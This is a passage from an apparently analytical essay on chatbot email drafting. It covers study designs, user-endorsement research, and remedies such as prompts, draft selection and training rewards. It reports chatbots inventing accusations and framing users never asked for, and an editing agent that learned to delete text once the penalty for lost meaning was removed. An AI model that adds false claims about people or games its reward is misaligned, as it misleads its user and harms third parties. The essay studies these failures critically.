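| Conflict | Everything went to plan; a colleague's work came late |
| Instruction | "Turn this into an email"; "Make it professional"; "Make it stronger" |

These combine into 18 versions of each situation. *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of how people write emails with a sensitive tone, suggests suitable situations, such as giving critical feedback, handling a conflict between colleagues and asking a supervisor for support. Researchers should also include some dull ones, such as moving a meeting, because much office email is dull. Twelve situations would make 216 requests. Running each request five times, always in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory off, would produce 1,080 drafts per model, or 60 per version.

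In scenarios where a colleague's work is late, the detailed notes and the finished draft should include an innocent reason, such as that Dan's team was waiting for data from another department. Coders could then check whether the chatbot keeps the reason or drops it and makes Dan's team look careless. A separate set of finished drafts would contain planted spelling and grammar errors, and the chatbot would be asked to correct only those. Researchers would know the smallest correct edit for each of these drafts, so they could measure how much more the chatbot changed.

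People with office experience would write one email for each of the 216 requests. Two coders would label all the emails without knowing who or what had written them. The main result, chosen in advance, could be the share of emails with at least one unrequested claim or reproach about a colleague that the coders rated at severity 2 or above. Separate counts would cover encouragement, moral judgements and omitted facts.

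Invented notes have no real sender, so at least a few situations should come from volunteers' own jobs. Before seeing any chatbot text, each volunteer would write the email unaided and rate from 0 to 100 how much they blame the colleague. Other people would read either that email or the chatbot's version and estimate the volunteer's rating. The researchers could then calculate both retention and directional bias for blame. Volunteers could also cross out anything in the chatbot's version that they hadn't meant.

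If sparse notes are the main problem, invented claims should become rarer as the user supplies more detail. A request to "make it stronger" may reasonably produce a harsher tone, but it shouldn't produce new facts. If accusations appear even when the notes say everything went to plan, the chatbot can't have taken them from a conflict in the notes.

The cost is manageable. At eight units per draft and ten seconds per unit, each coder would need about 24 hours for each model.

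## Whether accepting a draft makes its framing the sender's own

Suppose coders find four unrequested additions in the draft to Maria, but the worker has already read the email and sent it. A sceptic could reply that there is nothing left to complain about, because the worker could have deleted all four. In full, the argument goes:

1. The user can read the draft before sending it.
2. A user who reads a draft and sends it endorses its contents.
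3. If a user endorses something, nobody has imposed it.

The view that the framing of a sent message belongs to the sender, whoever or whatever wrote it, has some appeal. Managers have long signed letters that their secretaries drafted, and it would be patronizing to tell an adult who likes a draft that they don't really like it.

But the worker accepts the draft only after the chatbot has written it. Whether an addition is unrequested depends on the notes and the instruction, so "once again" remains unrequested even if the worker likes it. Accepting the draft can only change whose opinion the phrase expresses when Maria reads it.

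### Reading the draft

The worker can read a 47-word email before it is sent, unless the chatbot is an agent that sends messages itself, but may not read all of it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who had just written about social media with an assistant that suggested text as they typed. One participant read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, came to trust the assistant, and then began accepting suggestions without reading to the end.

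A careful reader also catches some additions more easily than others. The worker knows there were no reminders, so that phrase should stand out. "Failed to deliver" is accurate enough to be overlooked, and if the chatbot leaves out an innocent explanation for the delay, nothing on the screen will show the omission.

### Sending as endorsement

The people in those interviews often accepted a suggestion because they didn't disagree with it. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong", and ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment. Another deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" and kept the rest. Participants felt in control because they could reject anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas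 the assistant offered them.

The same researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment and found that people's essays took on much of the suggestions' slant towards certain topics. The assistant was an old, deliberately slanted model, so the effect may differ in size for email. But the office worker would probably accept "failed to deliver" because "it isn't wrong". Sending the email shows that the worker found it good enough, but they may not share every attitude in it.

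### What writers accept and what they object to

Röttger and colleagues asked the writers in their study of political paragraphs to edit the chatbot's version until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between that version and their own. The writers made edits in 23% of cases, and most of the edits were minor. They strictly preferred the chatbot's paragraph in 63% of cases. Convenience can't explain much of this preference, because they had already written a paragraph themselves. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the chatbot's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

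That looks like endorsement, but the researchers also asked the writers how much they agreed, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), that they would be okay with AI changing how they came across.

| Effect of the chatbot | Writers' average tolerance | Average change in readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seems clearer | 80.8 | +9.5 |
| Writing seems more informative | 72.5 | +23.4 |
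| Writing seems more relevant | 71.7 | +8.7 |
| Political opinion seems more extreme | 35.0 | +4.5 |

Most writers didn't want to seem more extreme, but on average the paragraphs they accepted made them seem so. The questions were about AI assistance in general, and some writers who objected to seeming extreme may have received a paragraph that had no such effect. But many writers probably approved a paragraph that had an effect they disliked.

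In Study 2, Röttger and colleagues tested whether writers accepted the chatbot's framing because they didn't know about it. Of 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and people less open to changing their views. Others read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or read about all four effects, and a control group saw no message. Those shown a message had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing. None of the messages significantly changed how often people edited the chatbot's paragraph or preferred it. The control group edited the paragraph 23.1% of the time and strictly preferred the chatbot's version 57.8% of the time.

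Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions is unlikely to explain the preference. This seems right, although with roughly 160 writers in each group the study could have missed a small effect. But a person can know that chatbots exaggerate and still not notice where one has done so. The warning didn't identify particular sentences or describe how the writer's own paragraph would come across. Study 2 is therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that users have never heard of the problem than against the idea that they can't find it in the text they're reading.

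Warnings sometimes work. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people doing a classification task made fewer errors after a message about the AI's mistakes, although in one of the three experiments the message didn't stop them following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping. Unlike someone doing a classification task, a writer judging the tone of a paragraph has no right answer to check against.

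### Editing a draft towards one's own style

Heavy editing might give a user a better claim to the result. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied people trying to make a chatbot's text their own. Their 81 participants chose tasks such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies, where most felt that personal style mattered. Each participant wrote two texts alone and produced four more by giving OpenAI's o4-mini some details, then editing its draft for at least two minutes.

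The researchers used software that scores how similar texts are in style, with 1 as the maximum. Where participants cared most about style, editing raised the drafts' similarity to their own unassisted writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to other chatbot drafts from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited drafts were still much closer to the chatbot's style than to the participants' own, and they resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled the participants' unassisted writing.

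The participants, however, rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 would prefer to work from a chatbot's draft in future. They may have overlooked traces of the chatbot's style, or the software may have measured features they didn't care about. The comparison was also slightly unfair to them, because their unassisted texts were for different tasks. But the researchers excluded anyone who never edited a draft, so the results leave out the least careful users.

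Changing a draft's style also doesn't necessarily change its framing, so a text can sound like its sender and still contain a commitment that began with the chatbot. One participant edited an apology to a friend for shouting in a restaurant. The edits included British spelling, the word "wrongly" and a joke about causing a scene, and an AI detector's score fell from near-certain AI to near-certain human. But the line "I am committed to making things right" stayed in. The participant may have meant it, or even put something like it in the notes.

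People may put less effort into editing a chatbot's drafts at work. According to an appendix to *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, when participants thought style mattered less, their edits removed only about half as much of the chatbot's style. Style would presumably matter even less in an email about March figures.

### A knowing trade or an unseen frame

One reading of these results is that users know what they are doing. Röttger and colleagues' writers had an alternative they had written themselves, and some had just read a warning, but they still chose the chatbot's paragraph. It was much clearer and more informative, with a modest increase in apparent extremity. Many sensible people would accept that trade-off, as they do when a human editor improves a letter but makes it slightly pompous. Users don't accept every draft, either. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative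 AI* (2026), participants were often dissatisfied with the first draft and asked for another.

The other reading is that people can't easily notice a frame they didn't choose. The worker has to think of "came" to see that "failed" is a choice, and a fluent draft gives no reason to look for another verb. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) supports this reading. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, chose the better one and explained why. Four times each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report 91% of the swaps. One person who had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate".

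Practice using AI may not help people much when they edit its drafts. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of scientific abstracts, found no significant difference between how frequent AI users and other authors edited AI-generated text.

Wu's participants had no stake in the answers, though, and people seem to notice swaps more often when the opinions are their own. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed a third to a half of the swaps when the subject was their moral or political views. Some of Wu's participants may also have noticed without saying so, since nine who never objected could describe the trick afterwards.

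The two readings probably apply to different additions. Deleting "once again" takes a second and leaves the email just as clear, so a worker who noticed the phrase and disliked it would have little reason to keep it. A confident tone that runs through a whole paragraph is harder to remove without rewriting the paragraph, so it is more believable that a worker noticed the tone, disliked it and kept it anyway. Three changes to Röttger and colleagues' design could help separate the readings.

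| Change | If writers knowingly accept the framing | If writers can't notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Writers predict how readers will rate the chatbot's version | Predictions are close to readers' ratings | Writers expect to come across much as they do in their own version |
| Researchers mark each addition | Few extra deletions | Many extra deletions |
| Writers earn money when readers judge their views accurately | Distortions shrink | Writers edit more, but most distortions remain |

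Marking a phrase may make it look like a mistake, so researchers should mark some harmless phrases too. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* found that paying people for originality changed how they approached the task. This suggests that how lightly people edit depends partly on motivation, but paying them to describe themselves accurately may not have the same effect.

### Endorsement that the draft produced

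Even if the worker notices "failed", thinks about it and agrees, the draft may have caused that agreement, which makes it less clear that the framing is the worker's own. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people across two experiments wrote about social issues, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The attitudes of those who used the assistant moved towards its position. According to Scientific American, they tended not to notice the bias or the change in their views, and warning them before or after made no difference.

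This is not always imposition, because people often take opinions from colleagues, editors and newspapers, and those opinions can still be their own. But if a colleague suggested "failed", the worker would recognize it as an opinion about Dan and could ask for the reasons. The chatbot puts the same opinion in a finished email that the worker requested for another purpose. The argument's last premise is most secure when the user has seen a plain alternative and still prefers the framed version. A worker who compares "came late" with "failed to deliver" and picks the second has made the reproach their own.

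### The people who never accepted anything

So far the argument has concerned only the sender. Maria and Dan didn't see or agree to the draft before it went out.

Maria will probably take the email, including "once again," as the worker's own account, based on working with Dan's team. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans emails in hypothetical personal and professional situations. Readers thought less of the sender when they knew that AI had written the message. But when nobody mentioned AI, their impressions were almost the same as when they knew a person had written it, even though 46% of them had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Readers still had overly positive impressions after being told that the sender might have used AI.

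Recipients also bear burdens that the sender never sees. Lewis Silkin notes that a grievance written with AI is likely to take longer to read than it took to generate.

Dan has the most to lose. The worker can agree to sound more cheerful or more extreme, because the consequences fall mainly on the worker, but can't waive Dan's interest in a fair account of what his team did. The worker's acceptance also isn't evidence that the framing is accurate. If the worker knew that Dan's team had been late in February, they would be adopting a true claim by accepting "once again", and Dan would have little to object to. If there was no earlier delay, the worker and the chatbot are both wrong about him, however sincerely the worker agrees.

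Dan is worse off than he would have been with the email the worker had in mind, which reported one late file. People often write unfair emails by hand, but that doesn't change the comparison. Even if the worker would have accused him anyway, the accusation would still need a basis.

### Why the sender remains answerable

The sender is usually the last person who can check a message and the only one who knows the facts behind it. Maria can't question the chatbot about what happened in March. If blaming the chatbot were a complete excuse, anyone could make an accusation and disown it later.

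Developers' terms and official rules also place responsibility on the user. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* define content as both the user's input and the chatbot's output, and include the line "You are responsible for Content". Those terms are a contract between OpenAI and its users, so they can't settle what either of them owes Dan. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which decides workplace disputes, has gone further. According to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*, rules that took effect on October 20, 2026 require people who use generative AI to prepare documents for a case to disclose it and check that the material is accurate. They must also confirm that any witness evidence reflects what the witness knows, in the witness's own words.

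Information Age's *Software developer loses case after using AI* reports that the Commission upheld the dismissal of a senior developer at a Fujifilm subsidiary. The Commission found that he had become "ungovernable", in part because he relied on AI to communicate with colleagues. The dispute began with a rude reply, which he blamed on a typo, so the case is not a precedent on framing added by a chatbot.

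People can be responsible for a message without believing it. An employee who signed a grievance without fully understanding its legal claims still has to withdraw a false allegation, but hasn't lied. This difference can have legal consequences. South Africa's whistleblowing law protects people who report wrongdoing in good faith and genuinely believe it happened, and Mondaq has published an article on whether a complaint drafted by AI can meet that test. An employee who skimmed past the word "corruption" can hardly have genuinely believed that it occurred, though the error was careless rather than the deliberate falsehood that the law refuses to protect.

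How much the sender feels like the author is a poor guide to responsibility. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers felt more ownership when an assistant's suggestions matched their voice, although 28–30% of their final drafts came from AI. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) describes people who claim authorship of AI-generated text that they don't feel they own. Dan's position is the same whether or not he feels that the text is his.

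Senders deserve less blame for framing a chatbot added if they had no fair chance to catch it. An agent may have sent the email without showing it to the user, an employer's software may rewrite every message automatically, or the user may not know the language well enough to notice that "failed" sounds reproachful. In such cases, the developer or employer is more to blame. Developers are also partly to blame in ordinary cases, since they can predict that many users will send a draft almost unchanged.

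In practice, an employer should find out which claims the sender stands by. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, advises employers who receive an AI-drafted grievance to ask the employee to explain what went wrong in their own words. Before speaking to Dan, Maria could take a minute to ask the worker when the earlier late deliveries were. If there weren't any, the worker should send a correction to everyone who received the email, even if the worker never noticed the words "once again".

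## What reduces unrequested framing, and at what cost

Maria may already have spoken to Dan by the time the worker sends her a correction, so it would be better to keep "once again" out of the original email. Users can word their requests more carefully, and developers can change how a tool selects drafts, displays them or learns to write them. Most of these remedies take time or remove something that users like.

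### Asking for less change

The easiest remedy is a better instruction. Chen and Chen compared four requests on the same short messages. The first was the ordinary request to polish a message and keep its meaning. The second was to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, with the added line "Do not change anything else." The third was for a more professional version, and the fourth was for a polish that preserved the writer's "exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity". The table gives the share of tokens each model changed and the share of the toxicity signal that remained, which is based on how well a trained reader model could still distinguish hostile writers from mild ones.

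| Request | Qwen3-14B: tokens changed | Qwen3-14B: signal kept | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens changed | Llama 3.1 8B: signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Grammar only | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Ordinary polish | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| More professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

Qwen3-14B preserved tone when asked, but only by changing almost nothing. It changed less than it did for the grammar request, so it may have left some mistakes. Llama still changed about as much as in an ordinary polish and made the typical message a third longer. With the request, though, more of the signal survived, and the share of messages Llama declined to edit in the toxicity test fell from 7.5% to 1.1%.

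The professional version did the most damage with both models. Llama kept only 42% of the politeness signal and made the typical message 50% longer. "Make it professional" is a natural request at work, and people who type it may expect to lose only their slang.

Across all the models and requests, for every 10% of tokens changed, the toxicity signal fell by about 9.7 percentage points and the politeness signal by 7.8, but the signal for a message's topic fell by less than one point. Chen and Chen attribute this to the similarity between careless and hostile writing. Three exclamation marks may be a habit or a sign of fury, and a model without information about the sender can't remove only the habitual ones. A user who wants a message to still sound angry may therefore have to accept rougher writing.

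For a finished draft, asking for grammar edits looks like the safest of the four requests. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models asked to make only grammar edits could still change an essay's meaning, but those models had also received an expert's feedback. The two studies also used different models and texts, so their results are hard to compare.

Van Nuenen tested a similar instruction on larger models, using personal stories. Asking GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone" reduced the average change across 13 measures of style by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations. Most of the remaining changes went in the same direction as before. The instruction seemed to limit what the models added more than what they removed. It roughly halved the increase in emotional words, but the models still cut nearly as many first-person pronouns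 and kept removing connectives such as "because". In an email, the instruction might therefore be more likely to stop a model from adding an upbeat closing line than from cutting a reason.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the instruction. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without the instruction (0.60) than Claude (0.93) or Gemini (0.97) did with it. All three companies have released newer models since van Nuenen collected the rewrites in March 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

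These studies started from finished texts, but Röttger and colleagues tested an instruction on paragraphs that chatbots wrote from bullet points, in a third study with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. They added 113 words to the chatbot's prompt, explaining that AI makes people's opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model shouldn't distort the writer's position. Without the instruction, the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than their own paragraphs did. With it, the shift was 6.2 points, but the 1.2-point difference could be due to chance (p = .08).

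Qwen3-14B could preserve a message's tone by leaving the message unchanged, but a chatbot given only bullet points has to write every sentence. This probably explains part of the difference between the two results, although the models and outcomes also differed. It suggests that "keep my tone" is a weak instruction when a chatbot drafts an email from notes.

### Choosing among several drafts

Röttger and colleagues had more success with a five-step method in which they let the chatbot write several paragraphs and picked one. They wanted the paragraph that made the writer seem about as extreme as the writer's own paragraph would have.

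1. The researchers trained a reward model on readers' ratings from their first study. Given a paragraph, it predicts where readers will place the writer's opinion, from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour).
2. They trained a second reward model on writers' bullet points and on readers' ratings of the paragraphs that those writers had written unaided. Given new bullet points, it predicts how the writer's own paragraph will come across. That prediction is the target.
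3. The chatbot wrote ten candidate paragraphs from the bullet points, and the first reward model scored each one.
4. A program compared each candidate's distance from the midpoint of 50 with the target's distance from 50. It multiplied the gap by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme than the target and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate.
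5. The writer received the candidate with the smallest result.

Suppose the target is 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint. The candidates in this table are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted opinion | Distance from 50 | Gap from the target | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 35 | 15, more extreme | 10.3 |
| B | 76 | 26 | 6, more extreme | 4.1 |
| C | 62 | 12 | 8, more moderate | 3.6 |

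The writer would get C, even though B is slightly closer to the target. The rule would also give a perfect score to a paragraph at 30, which takes the opposite side, because 30 is as far from the midpoint as 70. This would rarely matter when the chatbot has the writer's reasons, but it could matter with the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues found reversing the position of people's posts.

Selection cut the polarising shift by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers strictly preferred the AI-assisted paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% with no intervention.

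The likely reason is that selection also removed things the writers wanted. It reduced the chatbot's boost to their apparent confidence by 27.3%, to their clarity by 26.9% and to their apparent knowledge by 16.7%. Writers who seemed more extreme to readers also tended to seem more confident (r = 0.60), clearer (r = 0.52) and, to a lesser degree, more knowledgeable (r = 0.28). Selection generally weakened an impression more when it was more closely correlated with extremity.

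"The government must end this policy now" is firm, clear and extreme, and selection can't remove only the extremity. Selection can replace the paragraph with another, perhaps one containing "There is a good case for ending this policy", but that sentence is less confident as well as more moderate. Röttger and colleagues warn that developers have little incentive to trade confidence for moderation, since it makes their product less popular.

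The method is also less precise for individual writers than on average. The second reward model's predictions were off by an average of 9.3 points, more than the 7.4-point shift it was used to help correct. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out over hundreds of writers, but an individual writer may still get a paragraph that misrepresents them.

Removing invented accusations may involve fewer trade-offs than removing extremity. Deleting "once again" from an email doesn't make it less clear or make the sender seem less competent. A developer could have a chatbot write several versions of the email to Maria and choose the one with the fewest claims that the notes don't support. The developer would have to pay for the discarded drafts and would need a reliable way to count those claims.

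### Showing and limiting the changes

A tool can also show users what it has changed. LinkedIn did this in 2026, though for a different reason. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on July 30 the company announced it was removing "enhance your post", which rewrote users' posts with AI. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, users had also been able to rewrite messages this way.

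LinkedIn presented the removal as part of a campaign against AI slop, meaning low-quality or inauthentic machine-written posts. Hari Srinivasan, its chief product officer, promised a replacement that "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice". LinkedIn's concern was authenticity, not directional bias or added blame. Srinivasan said the company kept some AI help because users feel more confident when they run their posts through it, according to Tubefilter's *40% of LinkedIn posts are AI slop* (2026).

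LinkedIn launched the replacement, Post Proofreader, in September. *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as a tool for paying members that shows its suggestions as tracked changes, which users can review before applying. These quotations and descriptions show what LinkedIn intends, but not how often the suggestions change a post's meaning.

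Tracked changes make a new frame easier to notice. If the tool crosses out "came" and inserts "failed to arrive", the user sees both verbs. The user would also see a crossed-out explanation for the delay, which a clean copy would leave out. Tracked changes don't help with an email drafted from notes, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. Heavy edits also produce too many marks. In van Nuenen's study, the models increased the average number of commas in a story from about 8 to 13. A user who has just approved five commas may not look closely at the next change.

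Another design lets the user mark one sentence and has the software replace only that sentence. This guarantees that the rest of the message stays the same, which no instruction to the model can do. The design is inconvenient when correcting one sentence requires a change in the next. The model can also still add an accusation to the marked sentence.

Chatbots make some additions because they lack information, so a chatbot could ask questions before it writes. It might ask the worker whether to give a reason for the delay. In Röttger and colleagues' main study, bullet points constrained the chatbot only slightly more than a bare number did, so a few short answers may not improve the tone much, though they could replace invented facts with real ones. The questions would need careful wording, because "Did you send Dan's team any reminders?" invites a complaint the worker hadn't planned. Answering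 three questions may also take longer than writing a two-sentence email.

A tool could also flag each claim that has no support in the notes. In the draft to Maria, it would highlight "repeated reminders" and "once again". The general warnings that Röttger and colleagues tried had no reliable effect on what writers accepted, but a flag would point to the exact phrase to check. The tool would probably miss "failed", which is accurate but incomplete, and it would miss omissions unless it also checked the notes against the draft. It would have to ignore harmless additions such as "Hi Maria", or people would soon stop looking at the highlights.

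These points about marking, asking and flagging follow from how the designs work, not from trials of them.

### Training for small and faithful edits

Tracked changes are most useful when the user can accept some and reject others. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) point out in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* that models often make scattered edits that depend on one another, so a user can't apply them selectively. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to suggest self-contained edits to toxic, unserious or hard-to-follow arguments from online discussions.

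Their reward had two parts. The first was the share of suggested edits that passed three automatic checks. An edit had to keep the sentence's meaning similar, avoid making it less fluent, and add and delete text in a pattern like that of human editors. The second was how appropriate the whole argument became with only the passing edits applied. An edit that improved the tone by changing the meaning therefore lowered the first part and added nothing to the second.

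The results for 225 test arguments show what this training cost.

| Training | Edits that passed all three checks | Arguments that became appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Reward for appropriateness alone | 31.6% | 89.8% |
| Full reward | 66.9% | 42.2% |

The full reward more than doubled the share of passing edits compared with the reward for appropriateness alone, but the model fixed fewer than half as many arguments. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that some arguments may be impossible to make civil without changing what they claim.

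They then ran the trained model on its own output for 11 rounds, and the share of appropriate arguments rose by 24 percentage points. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it replaced, but together the edits moved the arguments away from their original meaning. Human judges still ranked the eleventh-round version first for overall quality in 82% of comparisons. As with Röttger and colleagues' writers, the text people liked best was not the most faithful. Developers who train a model on quality judgements like these could therefore reward changes in meaning.

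Drift is a practical problem for users too. Someone who asks a chatbot for "one more improvement" five times should compare the last version with the first, because each change may look small on its own.

This study checked whether edits preserved meaning by measuring the similarity of embeddings, which often barely changes when one decisive word does. An edit that added blame by inserting "once again" might well pass. The task also differs from ordinary editing because the aim was to make arguments more acceptable. Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that such a system could be used for tone policing, and recommend that the writer accept or reject each suggestion.

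A reward that leaves out meaning can have worse effects. *RLDE* (2026) trained an agent to edit documents and tested removing the penalty for lost meaning. Without the penalty, the agent learned to delete text, and its edited texts were only 55% as long as the originals, compared with 97% under the full reward. An email to Maria cut to half its length might read well but no longer explain why the client report is late.

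Rewarding small edits risks teaching a model to return the text unchanged, since that is the smallest edit possible. Zhu and colleagues could guard against this because they worked with computer code. They rewarded small repairs only if the program then worked, and gave every failed repair a score of −0.2, however small it was. There is no equivalent test for whether an email is better. A developer could plant spelling mistakes in emails and reward a model for fixing them with the fewest changes. That would suit proofreading, but it wouldn't teach the model what to leave out when it drafts from notes.

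### Standing instructions from the developer

Companies can also reduce unrequested framing without retraining a model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Published rules against moralizing are more effective if the system prompt is consistent with them. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a case in which one line of a product's system prompt appears to have created a bias.

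Researchers examined "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X in which the chatbot Grok writes three points of context for a post. X had published the instructions. The researchers gave Grok 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, five times each, and had GPT-5.4 classify the resulting 1,170 points. For the posts in favour, 35% of the points supported the author's position and 10% opposed it. For the posts against, most of the points supported the author's position and 4% opposed it.

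The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good response, and the researchers removed each in turn. Without the guideline to offer insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so its effect would have been hard to predict from its wording.

Grok was explaining posts, not editing them, and the sample was small. But developers of writing tools could use the same method. They could give a model identical notes with and without each line of its instructions, and count the framing it adds. "Be warm and motivating" would be an obvious line to test. Removing it might make the chatbot's own replies duller, so a developer might prefer to apply it to conversation but not to text that users will send.

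Adding a good instruction to the system prompt seems to reduce framing less than removing a bad one. In their main experiment, Tsirtsis and colleagues instructed the models in the system prompt to keep the user's voice and meaning, but the edits still favored one side. A strict rule could also remove criticism that the user needs. If a company told its model never to write anything critical of a person, the tenant with the broken heating would get a useless letter.

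### A prompt and a check for the email to Maria

The office worker can't retrain the chatbot, but can write a better request and read the result in a more useful order. The prompt below is a reasoned but untested suggestion.

> Write an email to Maria from the notes below, in one or two sentences plus a greeting. Use only the facts in the notes. Do not add earlier incidents, reasons, motives, criticism or encouragement. Keep my verbs where you can. If you need a fact that isn't there, ask me. Under the email, list anything you added.
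>
> Notes: March figures from Dan's team came Thursday, two days late, so the client report goes out Monday.

The length limit comes first because a chatbot that has to write 100 words from 17 words of notes will have to add material that isn't in them. The prompt names the additions to avoid because these notes have little tone to preserve. It asks the chatbot to keep the verbs so that "came" isn't replaced. The list under the email is only a convenience, since a model that doesn't identify "failed" as a reproach won't list it.

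The worker should still check the draft, with the notes beside it. Applied to the original draft, the check goes like this:

1. Read each phrase about a person and consider what Maria could ask about it. She could ask when the worker sent the "repeated reminders", and there weren't any, so the phrase has to go. She could also ask whether the delay was the team's fault. The worker doesn't know, so "failed to deliver" becomes "came".
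2. Look for words that imply a history or a motive, such as "again", "continues to" or "chose to". This catches "once again".
3. Cover the last sentence and see whether Maria would miss anything. She wouldn't miss the setback or the opportunity.
4. Go back to the notes and find each fact in the draft. Thursday, the two days, the client report and Monday are all there, and "therefore" keeps the connection between the delay and the new date.

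The email that remains is short:

> Hi Maria, The March figures from Dan's team came on Thursday, two days late. The client report will therefore go out on Monday.

Other tasks need a different prompt. If the worker had already written the email, asking the chatbot to fix only the spelling and grammar would be safer than asking for a new draft. For the tenant's complaint, the prompt should ban only criticism that the notes don't support. A message that accuses someone also needs a more careful check than one that moves a meeting.

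The instructions in the prompt are more than three times as long as the notes, so they are worth typing only if the worker saves and reuses them. For this email, it would be quicker to put "Hi Maria" above the notes and send them.
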